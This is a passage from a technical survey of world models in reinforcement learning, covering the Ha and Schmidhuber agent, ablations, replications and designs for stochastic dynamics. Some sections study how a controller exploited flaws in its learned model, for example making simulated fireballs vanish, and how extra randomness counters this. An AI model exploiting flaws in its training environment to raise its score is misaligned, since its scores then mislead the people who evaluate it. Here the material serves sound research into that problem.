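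The row for τ = 1.00 is the most informative about M, because there the samples follow the distribution that M learned. The controller passed the threshold in the real game, but it scored 277 steps higher inside M, an overestimate of about a third. M may be easier than the real game for any agent, for example because the agent dies only when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. Or the search may have found behaviour that raises the score only in M. A random policy's score inside M would help to separate these explanations, but Ha and Schmidhuber do not report it. If the random policy had survived for about 210 steps in M, as it did in the real game, then M would be about as hard as the real game for an agent that was not selected to do well in M, and the search would be the likelier cause of the controller's higher score.

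### How the controller beat the model

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the search found a controller whose behaviour worked in M but not in the real game. The agent moved in a way that kept the monsters inside M from firing at all during some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it fade, and in some games fireballs vanished after the monsters had fired them.

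Ha and Schmidhuber trace this first to M's training data. M is an approximation, and it is most likely to be wrong in situations unlike those in the recordings it was trained on. A search that tries thousands of controllers will find some that lead M into such situations and survive longer because of M's errors.

Game length probably makes this worse, although the paper doesn't mention it. Random games last 210 steps on average with a spread of 108, so the recordings can contain hardly any games of 1,000 steps or more. But when a controller survives inside M, M has to simulate up to 2,100 steps.

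They also point out that 1,024 of C's 1,088 inputs come from M's hidden state and cell vector, the model's equivalent of a game engine's memory. C can therefore respond to signs of a fireball before it is visible, and the search can look for movements that push M's memory away from states that produce fireballs.

This account is plausible, but Ha and Schmidhuber did not test it. They could have trained a controller inside M without access to h and c, to see whether the trick disappeared. They also don't say how many controllers used the trick, or how those controllers scored in the real game.

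*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the failure a formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its expected total reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

An exploitable model ranks two policies in the wrong order. For example, one policy might dodge fireballs while the other makes imaginary fireballs vanish. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that doubled every policy's survival time would not be exploitable. A model that gave every policy the same score, as roughly happens at τ = 0.10, would not be exploitable either, because it doesn't rank any policy above another.

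The temperature table cannot show a reversal of this kind because it gives each controller's score only in the version of M where that controller learned. To show one, Ha and Schmidhuber would have needed to score two controllers in the same version of M and then in the real game.

The 2026 paper also proves that exploitability is very hard to avoid. If the sets of states and actions are finite and the available policies include all slight variations of at least one policy, then every model is exploitable unless it gives all policies the same score or ranks them exactly as the environment does. The proof uses the fact that both J and Ĵ change smoothly as the policy's action probabilities change. If the two rankings differ, some small change to a policy raises one score and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change are the exploiting pair.

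Under the theorem, even a tiny reversal counts, though the paper concedes that tiny reversals are unlikely to matter in practice. The theorem also does not strictly cover the Doom controller, which takes continuous inputs and, because it is linear, can represent only a narrow range of policies. It gives reason to expect some reversal in almost any learned model, but not one as large as the one produced by the vanishing fireballs.

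*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits Ha and Schmidhuber, and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues, with establishing the term "model exploitation", though Ha and Schmidhuber wrote of "cheating" the world model. The worry predates both papers, since control researchers wrote about exploiting a model's uncertainty as early as 1996.

The story has since become a standard cautionary tale. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. The paper groups it with cases where agents exploit flaws in their environment, separate from cases where they exploit a badly chosen reward, such as an agent that circled a lagoon in a boat-racing game to hit the same targets repeatedly. That seems right for Doom, because survival time was a sensible measure and the flaw was in the simulated game.

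However, their retelling ends with the exploit. It mentions neither the temperature nor the controller that later survived for 1,092 steps in the real game, so a reader could easily conclude that learning inside M had failed. It also relies on the 2018 text and adds no new evidence.

### Extra randomness and its cost

To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made M less predictable. A trick such as extinguishing a fireball depends on M responding in a particular way to a particular movement. When M's samples vary more, the same movement may work in one game and fail in the next, so it adds less to a controller's average score over 16 games. Dodging is more robust because keeping away from fireballs helps even when their paths vary.

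This remedy requires a model that outputs a distribution, which is one reason Ha and Schmidhuber give for choosing the MDN-RNN. They argue that deterministic models, like those in Schmidhuber's early systems, are easy for a controller to exploit wherever they are wrong. With a distribution, one can train C in a more random version of any environment, even a deterministic one. They also thought that models that estimate their own uncertainty would help but not entirely solve the problem. Later researchers have trained controllers on ensembles of models.

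Raising τ also makes the model less realistic. Above τ = 1, fireballs wander in ways they never do in Doom, and the agent sometimes dies for no apparent reason. At τ = 1.30 the model was so hard that the controller learned less. It scored 753 in the real game, which exceeds the threshold by much less than the standard error of 14. Its scores varied far less than those of the controller from τ = 1.15, with a spread of 139 instead of 556, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky. It might be the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid very early deaths.

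Scores inside M don't help in choosing the temperature. They fall steadily as τ rises, so the highest is at τ = 0.10, while the real score is highest at τ = 1.15. The method therefore needed the real game for tuning, even though C never learned in it. Running five sets of 100 games is easy in Doom but could be expensive or dangerous with a robot. Because 1,092 is the highest of five results, it is probably a slightly optimistic estimate of what the method achieves at τ = 1.15.

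How well the remedy works is less certain than the table makes it look. The difference between 868 at τ = 1.00 and 1,092 at τ = 1.15 is about three standard errors, so luck in the test games is an unlikely explanation. But with one controller per temperature, luck in training remains possible. When Wellmer and Kwok trained a controller inside M without adjusting the temperature, it survived for 849 ± 499 steps over 1,000 real games. This agrees closely with the 868 and confirms that a controller can learn in M and pass the threshold. They add in a footnote that they were unable to reproduce the temperature results, without saying what they got instead. (Their own remedy, which randomly switches off parts of M while C learns, reached 933.)

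It may matter that Wellmer and Kwok ended a game in the model by sampling from the predicted probability of death, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber used the 50% cutoff. Ha's released code uses another temperature, 1.25, and according to his notes its controller survives more than 900 steps on average in the real game. So the finding that a controller can learn inside M has held up, but the evidence that raising the temperature adds about 200 steps comes mainly from the original experiment.

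### Two simple games

Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledge that random play supplied good enough data because both tasks are relatively simple. This result is still surprising for the racing game. Wellmer and Kwok measured a score of −53 for random driving, which corresponds to visiting about 5% of the tiles in 1,000 frames. If Ha and Schmidhuber's random agent drove similarly, V and M learned from cars that covered little of the track, and C then used their features to complete whole laps. This probably worked because one stretch of track looks much like another.

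V reproduced the bricks on Doom's walls but missed the tiles on the racing track. The agent still scored 906, presumably because it could steer by the edges of the road. Missing details would matter more in a task that depends on a small object. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training V together with an M that predicts rewards, so that V learns to keep what affects the score. But they note that this V might need retraining for every new task, whereas one trained on images alone can be used for several.

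They also doubt that a network as small as M could store everything an agent would learn in a more complicated world. Networks trained by backpropagation tend to lose old knowledge as they learn from new data, so repeated rounds of data collection would put M at risk of forgetting. They propose larger models or an external memory as possible solutions. Neither 2018 experiment tested M in this way, because each trained it only once on a fixed set of recordings.

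## Replications and ablations of the model's parts

In an ablation, researchers remove or disable one part of a system, or skip its training, and measure what changes. Ha and Schmidhuber only tried removing M. Later researchers tested whether M and the encoder need to be trained, in the 2018 agent and its successors.

### A predictor with random weights

In 2018 Corentin Tallec, Léonard Blier and Diviyan Kalainathan rebuilt the racing agent. Their version averaged 860 ± 120 points, compared with 906 for the original. They attributed the gap to running a smaller evolutionary search, because they had less computing power. When they left M at its initial random weights and trained only V and C, the agent averaged 870 ± 120. Others later reused their code, including Risi and Stanley (2019) in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*.

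If each average covers 100 games, as in the original experiment, its standard error is 12 points, so the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. Training M brought no measurable gain, but the agent with a random M scored well above the 788 that Ha and Schmidhuber's best controller reached without any M.

Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan's explanation is that a random recurrent network still mixes past latent vectors into its hidden state, which therefore carries the car's speed. A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose one latent number, p, gives the car's position, and one unit of the network happens to compute

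h(t+1) = ½ h(t) + ½ p(t).

This unit holds an average h of past positions, in which each position counts half as much as the one that came after it. If the car moves a distance v per frame, the average lags behind the current position p by 2v. A linear controller that subtracts h from p therefore gets twice the speed, although nobody trained the unit to measure speed. A real LSTM is more complicated, but it has 256 units, and the evolutionary search only has to find some combination of them that helps with driving.

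The result undercuts the claim that the useful features in racing come from learned prediction. Memory of the last few frames seems to be enough, even if a random network provides it. The Doom result is unaffected, because M has to generate the game in that experiment. An M with random weights would produce latent vectors unrelated to Doom, with no fireballs to dodge, and C could learn nothing useful from them.

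One weakness of the replication is that its trained M was not a very good predictor. Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan noticed that it quickly learned the easy part of the dynamics but mostly failed to capture long-term effects and multiple possible outcomes. This M may also have differed from the original. Risi and Stanley, who used the same code, report 384,071 parameters for M, compared with 422,368 in the original. Their total matches an M that shares one set of mixture weights across all 32 latent dimensions, has two extra outputs, presumably for the reward and the end of the game, and includes the second set of LSTM constants that the PyTorch library adds. A better predictor might have given C better features, but scores were already close to 900, which left little room for improvement.

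### A predictor that learns only from reward

*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) kept a trained model but removed the prediction loss, to test whether a model would learn to predict simply because the agent needed it to.

Freeman and colleagues train an agent with a method they call observational dropout. At each frame, the agent receives the real observation with probability p, the peek probability, and otherwise receives the model's prediction from the previous observation and action. That previous observation may itself be a prediction, so the model can run on its own output for many frames until the next real observation resets it. The policy gets no signal to distinguish real observations from generated ones. An evolutionary-style search adjusts the policy and model together to increase the reward in the real game, and training never compares the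 model's output with the true picture.

For the racing game, they compressed the pictures with a VAE trained on random driving, as in 2018. The model was a small network without recurrent memory that output the change in z. The agent could still drive around the track when it received only 30% of the real frames. At that rate, it has to drive through ten or more generated frames in a row about eight times in a full game of 1,000 frames. Decoded into pictures, the model's output showed the car shifting relative to the road and bends coming up. It also showed a bend that did not exist, until a real frame corrected it.

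These models were only partly predictive. The racing model tended not to predict the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view. In a grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids fires, one typical model learned to predict the effect of moving down or right but not of moving up or left. The agent could manage with reliable predictions for two directions, so training on reward did not require the model to learn the others.

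Freeman and colleagues also tested the models as sources of features. They froze each racing model and trained a linear controller on the outputs of its hidden layer alone. On average, these controllers did best with models trained at a peek probability of about 40%. The policy needed the model less during training when the agent peeked more often, and the agent lost track of the game when it peeked too little. This suggests that features improve when an agent has to rely on its model. The evidence is better than that from the 2018 comparison, although it comes from only five models at each setting.

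In another task, where the agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart, some of the models that emerged were good enough to train a new policy entirely inside them. These models could also beat a model of the same size trained explicitly to predict, but the advantage disappeared when Freeman and colleagues made the explicitly trained model ten times wider. So a prediction loss isn't always necessary, but with enough capacity, training with one works at least as well.

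### An encoder that never reconstructs

Risi and Stanley dropped the separate training of V as well as M. They evolved all three parts together with a genetic algorithm, which copies the better agents and adds random noise to the copies' weights. The racing score was the only measure of success. After 1,000 generations with a population of 200, the best agent scored 888 ± 66. Another 200 generations with smaller mutations raised this to 903 ± 72, indistinguishable from the original 906.

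Based on the published settings, this took roughly 320,000 games, compared with about 1.8 million for the 2018 controller search. Pretraining V and M therefore does not clearly make training more efficient in racing, even when measured by the number of games played.

However, the agents did not learn to drive when Risi and Stanley left both V and M at random weights and evolved only C. Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan's agent did well with a random M, but its V was trained. The two results suggest that V, the encoder, is the part that needs training, though the experiments used different search algorithms and neither paired a random V with a trained M.

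To find out what the evolved encoder had learned, Risi and Stanley froze it and trained a decoder on its latent vectors. The decoder could reconstruct different road scenes from these vectors, but not from the output of a random encoder. Evolving the encoder for driving had evidently preserved much of the information that a reconstruction loss would have. The latent vectors also clustered by the action each picture required, such as turning left or right.

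Risi and Stanley's evidence that the evolved M predicts is weaker. They found that the activity of its hidden state departed furthest from its average near corners, and took this to confirm that predicting matters most there. But a memory of recent frames would also change near corners, because the frames themselves change. C also reads only the hidden state, so the layer that outputs M's predictions never affects the score, and selection can't improve it. Risi and Stanley propose training agents inside the evolved model as a next step, but that output layer would have to be trained first.

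They also tried binary latent vectors, made by passing the encoder's 32 outputs through a step function. Backpropagation has difficulty with step functions because a small change in the weights usually leaves the output the same, but a genetic algorithm needs no derivatives. The agents with binary latents performed about as well as the others, so the latent vector does not need to vary continuously, at least for racing.

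### Pixels or rewards

The encoder's training objective matters much more in tasks with more complicated movement. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) compared models that predict only the reward with models that also predict the next picture. The seven tasks were simulated control problems observed through a camera, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Instead of learning a policy, the agents tried out action sequences in the model and carried out the most promising, so differences between policies couldn't obscure differences between models.

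An agent that plans with a bad model also collects bad data. To separate the two effects, Babaeizadeh and colleagues pooled the data from all their agents and trained every model on the same recordings. The maximum score is 1,000, and each figure below is the 90th percentile of 100 test games, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Predicts rewards only | Predicts pictures, with dynamics in latent space | Predicts pictures, with dynamics in picture space |
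|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 217 | 502 | 503 |
| Walker, walk | 300 | 552 | 568 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 258 | 413 | 685 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 415 | 544 | 979 |
| Finger, spin | 171 | 373 | 148 |
| Reacher, easy | 996 | 994 | 981 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 985 | 996 | 910 |
| Average | 477 | 625 | 682 |

Predicting pictures helped on most of the tasks where there was room for improvement. A reward is only one number per step, while a picture is thousands of numbers, so a model that predicts pictures learns about parts of the scene that have not yet affected the reward.

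Babaeizadeh and colleagues varied how much of the picture one model had to predict. The model always received the whole picture as input, but its loss covered only part of the output. The more pixels the loss covered, the better the agent performed.

Predicting pictures is not enough by itself, though. Another design modelled the dynamics in latent space but calculated the reward from the decoded picture, and it averaged only 506, barely better than predicting rewards alone. Picture accuracy also mattered less consistently than the summary of the results suggests. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues shrank the models to make them less accurate, larger picture errors correlated strongly with lower scores on four of the seven tasks for each of two designs. There was practically no correlation on the finger and ball tasks.

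A more recent test used the third generation of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a policy inside a world model. Its encoder, recurrent model and decoder learn together, and errors in predicting pictures, rewards and the long-term value of a situation all adjust the same latent representation. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested two altered versions on 14 tasks. In one, the reward and value predictors still learned, but their errors no longer changed the representation. In the other, the decoder's errors no longer changed it. Dreamer's performance depended mainly on the decoder's errors, whereas earlier reinforcement learning algorithms had relied mostly on rewards and values.

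This seems to contradict Risi and Stanley, whose encoder learned from the racing score alone, but that encoder had to represent little more than a grey road on green grass, and it evolved over hundreds of thousands of games. Reward can train an encoder when the images are simple and many games can be played. Reconstruction is apparently a more useful training signal than reward on Dreamer's harder tasks.

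### Predicting latent vectors without pixels

A third option is to predict the encoder's own output for the next picture instead of pixels or rewards. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together, with this output as the only prediction target. Because the model never has to produce a picture, the encoder can in principle leave out details that don't help to predict what comes next.

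Such training has an obvious way to fail. If the encoder gives every picture the same latent vector, the prediction is always right and the latent vector is useless. This is called collapse. LeWorldModel (LeWM for short) prevents it by adding one term to the prediction error:

L = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z),

where ẑ is the predicted latent vector, z is the encoder's output, Z is a batch of latent vectors from many pictures, and λ is a weight, set to 0.1. SIGReg measures how far the batch as a whole is from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. It projects the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and applies a statistical test for a bell curve to the numbers along each. If a distribution has the right bell curve in every direction, a theorem guarantees that it is the desired Gaussian. When all pictures have the same vector, every projection is a single point, and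 the penalty is large.

The KL term of the 2018 autoencoder applies to each picture separately, so it encourages collapse, and only the reconstruction loss counteracts this. LeWM has no decoder and therefore no reconstruction loss, so it needs a penalty on the whole batch.

Earlier models avoided collapse in other ways. PLDM, the closest relative of LeWM, has a seven-term loss that includes penalties for latent dimensions that vary too little across images or duplicate one another. DINO-WM uses an encoder pretrained on about 124 million images and then frozen, which keeps it from collapsing while the predictor trains but also from adapting to the task.

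Maes and colleagues tested all three models by giving the agent a picture of the goal and having it search for actions whose predicted final latent vector was close to the goal's. LeWM was the best of the three at pushing a T-shaped block into place and at moving a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWM on a task with a cube and a robot arm. LeWM planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM because it represents each picture with far fewer numbers.

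On the simplest task, walking through a door between two rooms, LeWM did worse than both of the models it was compared with. Maes and colleagues suggest this is because SIGReg forces the latent vectors to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian, even though the scene has only two meaningful numbers, the agent's coordinates. However, a linear readout could recover the agent's position from LeWM's latent vectors as accurately as from PLDM's, so the problem may lie in the predictor or in the distances between latent vectors, which the planner relies on.

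A decoder trained afterwards, only for inspection, recovered the overall scene from LeWM's latent vectors, but predicted sequences of the robot arm lost finer details such as the angle of the gripper. LeWM also makes a single prediction, trained with squared error, so it cannot represent two different outcomes.

None of the models in this comparison learned by reconstruction. The results therefore show that a world model can learn without pixel targets, but not whether it learns better without them. They are also consistent with the earlier finding that reward alone is a poor training signal, since the next latent vector, like an image, gives the model many numbers to predict at every step.

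Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) later found in *Beyond a Single Latent Space* that LeWM's average success across five tasks fell from 59.1% to 38.6% when the goal was 100 environment steps away instead of 50. Success fell from 56% to 20% on the block-pushing task but did not fall on the cube task. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulating prediction errors and to latent distances that hardly distinguish between states far from the goal. Because of the second problem, an agent can fail at long range even when its predictions are good.

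### Randomising the model on purpose

All these ablations tested whether training a part makes the agent better. Wellmer and Kwok instead deliberately made M less reliable while C learned inside it, so that C would find it harder to exploit M's flaws. During M's own training, they switched off each input and hidden unit with a probability of 5%. While C learned, they raised this to 10% and drew a new set of units to switch off at every step, which made M a slightly different simulator each time. In the real game, M ran with all its units.

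In racing, this raised the real score of controllers trained inside M from 388 to 610 ± 267, a much larger gain than in Doom.

Their Doom score of 933 steps is below the 1,092 that Ha and Schmidhuber reached with a raised temperature, but the two figures come from different implementations. They argue that their method is more general, because temperature requires a model that outputs a probability distribution, while any neural network can run with some units missing. Removing units also changes M's predictions, not only the samples drawn from them.

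The closest experiment to varying the temperature was adding Gaussian noise to the latent vectors while C learned, which resembles the effect of the wider Gaussians at a high temperature. The racing score was 442 with a little noise and 180 with a lot, so random noise accounts for only a small part of the improvement to 610.

The improvement came from varying the missing units while C learned, not from a more accurate M. Training with missing units made M predict racing less accurately, with a test loss of 3.57 compared with 3.10 for ordinary training (lower is better). When C learned inside this less accurate M with all units switched on, it scored −36, about as badly as random driving. C also scored no better than random when M's predictions were averaged over ten sets of missing units, which gave it a single smoothed simulator.

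M must still be trained with some units switched off. When Wellmer and Kwok switched off units in an M that had not been trained this way, the controller survived only 339 steps in Doom and scored −43 in a slightly modified version of the racing game. One would expect a badly trained simulator to fail like this, so the result supports the view that training M matters when M replaces the game. It also shows that the most accurate M is not necessarily the best one to learn in. Wellmer and Kwok estimate that switching off more units stops helping between 10% and 20%, where the simulated task becomes too different from the real one.

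### How much an easy task can settle

If an agent does equally well without a trained part, the task doesn't require that part to be trained. This conclusion is firm for the task tested, but it is weak evidence about harder ones. The racing task leaves little room for differences among the best agents. Risi and Stanley list a deep Q-network with no world model that scored 893 ± 41. In the comparison of pixels and rewards, every model scored above 900 on the reacher and ball tasks, so those two tasks alone would have suggested that predicting pictures is pointless.

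Easy tasks can also make a bad model look good. Freeman and colleagues describe balancing a pole that is already upright by choosing equations of motion at random, calculating a linear controller that would stabilise a pole that obeyed them, and using that controller on the real pole. This works for a wide range of wrong equations, so the controller's success is not evidence that the model can predict anything.

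A task would have to require a longer memory to separate a trained M from a random one. In the simplified unit described earlier, the weight of each past position halves at every frame, so less than a millionth of it is left after 20 frames. Such a short memory is enough for measuring speed, which takes two recent frames, but not for remembering a sign the agent passed 200 frames ago. An M trained to predict might do better at that, if remembering the sign improved its predictions.

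## Comparing ways to represent stochastic dynamics

If a predictor replaces the game rather than only supplying features, it must generate the game's chance events itself, and a controller can learn to handle only the futures that the predictor can produce. Researchers have tried several forms of output, and a small example shows how they differ.

### A coin toss as the next state

Suppose the next state is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and nothing in the model's input helps predict which. As with the road that bends left or right, a model trained with squared error learns to predict 0, a value that never occurs.

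The best single Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives each real outcome a log-density of

ln N(±1; 0, 1²) = −½ ln(2π) − ½ = −1.42,

and only 19% of its samples fall within 0.2 of +1 or −1. Two Gaussians, one around each outcome, with weights of ½ and a spread of 0.1, give

ln ½ + ln N(1; 1, 0.1²) = −0.69 + 1.38 = +0.69,

and 95% of their samples fall that close. Narrower Gaussians would raise the score without limit, because the outcomes are exact numbers, so real training needs something to prevent this. In the 2018 agent, the noise in V's latent vectors does so.

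If the state has a second number that always equals the first, the next state is either (+1, +1) or (−1, −1). A model with a separate mixture for each number fits each one perfectly, but it samples their components independently, so half of its samples are (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), which are impossible. With ten numbers linked this way, only one sample in 512 would be a possible state.

This has little effect on the training loss. Separate mixtures score 2 × 0.69 = 1.38 on the pair, and a mixture that chooses one component for both numbers scores 2.07, only ln 2 more. The 2018 model has separate mixtures, so a fireball that should change several latent numbers at once can come out half-formed.

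A model can avoid impossible pairs by drawing the numbers in order, each conditional on the ones before it. It can also draw one random variable first and make all the numbers depend on it.

### Putting chance into the transition

In a deterministic model, the state s follows a fixed rule:

s(t+1) = g(s(t), a(t)).

In a deterministic model, the same starting state and actions always produce the same sequence of states. The model can still predict a distribution over images at each step, but its samples aren't consistent over time. A ball that went left in one frame may appear on the right in the next, because the state doesn't record which side was sampled.

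The MDN-RNN avoids this by feeding its own samples back in. Once it has received a latent vector that encodes a fireball on the left, its later predictions can follow that fireball. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) still uses mixture outputs, in a model that predicts latent vectors without reconstructing images, and interprets each mixture component as one kind of transition. The choice of component is not passed to the next step, so only the sampled state preserves its effects.

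A latent-variable model makes the transition itself random. The stochastic model that Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested on Atari games has the form

u(t+1) ~ p(u | s(t), a(t))

s(t+1) = g(s(t), a(t), u(t+1)),

where u is a list of random numbers that the model draws at every step. In the example with two linked numbers, u could be a single coin toss that sets both.

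Training is harder than for a mixture because the recordings contain pictures but not the values of u. The probability of a picture is a sum over everything u might have been, which is too expensive to compute. Variational training replaces it with a lower bound, using two networks. The prior, p(u), predicts u from the past alone. The posterior, q(u), also receives the picture that followed, so it can infer what u must have been. For any q,

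ln p(o) = ln E_q[ p(o | u) p(u) / q(u) ] ≥ E_q[ ln p(o | u) ] − KL( q(u) ‖ p(u) ),

where o is the next picture and E_q is an average over draws from q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Training maximises the right-hand side, summed over time steps. The first term is high when u contains enough to reconstruct the picture, and the KL term charges for whatever the posterior put into u that the prior did not predict.

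For the linked pair, the prior gives each side of the coin a probability of ½, and the posterior, which is conditioned on the outcome, gives all its probability to the side that came up. Subtracting the KL term, ln 2 = 0.69, from the reconstruction term, 2 × 1.38 = 2.77, gives a bound of 2.07, the same as the score of the shared mixture. The ln 2 penalty for the coin toss is subtracted only once, however many numbers depend on the toss, whereas separate mixtures incur it once per number.

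During a rollout, the posterior has no next picture to use, so the model samples u from the prior. The quality of the prior limits the quality of the generated futures.

### Four Atari games

Buesing and colleagues compared the designs on data from trained agents playing four Atari games. The training set for each game had 100 million transitions, and the models predicted sequences of ten frames. The autoregressive models generate every frame in full and feed it back as input, either from a buffer of recent frames or through a recurrent network. The state-space models instead roll only a compact state forward.

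The figures below show how much each model improved the log-likelihood of test data over a baseline that treats frames as independent of each other, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of the natural logarithm) per pixel:

| Model | Bowling | Centipede | Ms. Pac-Man | Surround | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, buffer | – | – | 1.9 | – | 1.0 |
| Autoregressive, recurrent | −0.9 ± 3.4 | 5.6 ± 0.3 | 4.3 ± 0.5 | −4.7 ± 12.2 | 2.0 |
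| Deterministic state and decoder | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 3.5 ± 0.2 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | −0.4 ± 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Deterministic state, random decoder | 0.5 ± 0.0 | 5.0 ± 1.3 | 2.4 ± 3.0 | 0.7 ± 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Stochastic state | 0.6 ± 0.0 | 5.6 ± 1.0 | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Stochastic state, jumpy | – | – | 3.0 ± 2.0 | – | 13.6 |

Small differences per pixel add up over a frame's 32,000 pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, the gap between the stochastic and the fully deterministic model is about 125 nats per frame.

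This comparison is unusually well controlled because the three ordinary state-space models have the same number of parameters and do the same computation, except that the deterministic versions use the mean of u where the stochastic one uses a sample. The stochastic-state model clearly beats the fully deterministic model in every game. Its lead over the model with a random decoder is less certain because the spreads over five runs overlap in Centipede and Ms. Pac-Man. A random decoder can make the pixels within a frame consistent but cannot keep successive frames consistent.

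The recurrent autoregressive model performs as well as the stochastic one in two games and erratically in the others. Its design is the closest of the six to that of the MDN-RNN, except that it feeds back whole images.

Generated frames show the same differences. When a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man could turn either way at a corridor, the deterministic model split the ghost's image in two, and the image eventually dissolved. Each sample from the stochastic model showed an intact ghost going one way. Buesing and colleagues reproduced this in a toy example, a bouncing ball that also drifts slightly at random. The deterministic model drew a blurred ball, while the stochastic model drew a sharp ball on a plausible path.

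The jumpy model predicts at a coarser time scale by skipping frames, so it needs fewer predictions to reach the same moment. It joins the actions between predicted frames into one list and adds up their rewards. It ran 13.6 times as fast as the slowest model, but its likelihood was somewhat lower and much more variable.

The best model of the game was not the best one for the agent. Buesing and colleagues gave their models to an agent for Ms. Pac-Man that runs five short rollouts before each action and passes a summary to its policy. Agents with deterministic models outperformed those with stochastic models by a large margin. They suspect that five samples are too few, so the summaries vary from luck alone. This agent uses its model as a source of features, and for that purpose a steady, slightly wrong summary may well be more useful than a noisy, correct one. (Training the model did matter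 here, in contrast to the racing game. An agent whose model had random weights did substantially worse.)

### A state in two parts

A state made only of random variables preserves information poorly over many steps. For example, if each step redraws a stored number with a standard deviation of 0.1 around its previous value, the accumulated standard deviation after 100 steps is 0.1 × √100 = 1. The stored value then no longer reliably shows whether the number started at +1 or −1. The model could learn to set the noise to zero for such numbers, but training may not find that solution.

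The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) therefore splits the state into a deterministic part h and a random part z. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it for an agent called PlaNet:

- memory: h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))
- prior: z(t) ~ p(z | h(t))
- posterior: z(t) ~ q(z | h(t), o(t))
- picture and reward: o(t) ~ p(o | h(t), z(t)) and r(t) ~ p(r | h(t), z(t)).

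In the RSSM, as in the 2018 agent, z describes the current picture and h is the recurrent network's memory. Unlike V and M, which are trained separately, the RSSM's encoder, predictor and decoder are trained together on the variational bound. All information from a picture must pass through the sampled z, so h cannot pass a copy of the picture directly to the decoder.

PlaNet chooses its actions by planning, without a policy network. At every step it draws 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions, plays each one out in latent space and adds up the predicted rewards. It then fits a Gaussian to the best 100 sequences, draws new candidates from this distribution and repeats the process ten times. The agent carries out only the first action before planning again. It starts with five random games and collects more while planning with its partly trained model.

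Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks with camera images as the only observations. The table compares it with D4PG, a strong algorithm without a world model, and with the same planner using the real simulator:

| Task | PlaNet, 1,000 games | D4PG, 100,000 games | Planner with the real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, swing up | 821 | 862 | 850 |
| Reacher, easy | 832 | 967 | 964 |
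| Cheetah, run | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Finger, spin | 700 | 985 | 825 |
| Cup, catch | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Walker, walk | 951 | 968 | 994 |

Using the learned model lowered the planner's score by no more than about 6% on four tasks and by about 15% on the reacher and finger tasks. The planner only needs predictions 12 steps ahead, but PlaNet repeats each action two to eight times, so 12 steps cover 24 to 96 simulator frames.

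In an ablation, Hafner and colleagues replaced PlaNet's RSSM with either a purely stochastic state or a purely deterministic recurrent network. PlaNet did worse on all six tasks with the stochastic state and did not learn with the deterministic network.

This result is surprising because the physics in these simulators is deterministic. Hafner and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. The tasks may look random to the agent because a single image doesn't show the whole starting state. Or the noise may add a safety margin, so that the planner chooses action sequences that still work when events differ slightly from its predictions. The second explanation resembles Ha and Schmidhuber's reason for raising the temperature in Doom.

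The deterministic network's failure probably does not generalize. Hafner and colleagues found that a smoother activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) improved both reduced models but made little difference to the RSSM, so the gap between them and the RSSM depends partly on such details. Buesing and colleagues' agents did better with deterministic models. TD-MPC2, a later planner with a deterministic latent transition, is among the strongest methods for continuous control.

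### Categorical latent variables

PlaNet's z is a list of 30 Gaussian numbers. The second generation of Dreamer, in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), replaced them with 32 categorical variables, each of which takes one of 32 classes. The next network receives each sample as a list of 1,024 numbers, of which 32 are ones and the rest are zeros. Backpropagation can't pass through a discrete choice, so training uses the straight-through estimator, which calculates gradients as if the network had output the class probabilities instead of the sample.

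In the ablation on 55 Atari games, the agent did better with categorical variables than with Gaussian ones in 42 games, did worse in 8, and tied in 5. The paper lists four possible reasons but doesn't test them. A categorical prior can match a mixture of categorical posteriors exactly, while a Gaussian prior can't match a mixture of Gaussians. The sparse categorical code may generalise better. The straight-through estimator may keep gradients from growing or vanishing. Discrete variables may also suit abrupt events, such as entering a new room.

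The coin toss illustrates the first reason. If the sign of a Gaussian variable u decides the outcome, a bell curve can generate two separate results. After an outcome of +1, the true posterior is the right half of a bell curve, but the posterior network can only output a full one. The best compromise takes about 1.3 nats, compared with 0.69 for a categorical coin, and the bound falls from 0.69 to about 0.05. The model can represent both outcomes, but training optimizes the bound, which understates how well the model does so.

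The third generation, in Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, keeps categorical variables and splits the KL term in two:

L(dyn) = max( 1, KL( sg(q) ‖ p ) )

L(rep) = max( 1, KL( q ‖ sg(p) ) ),

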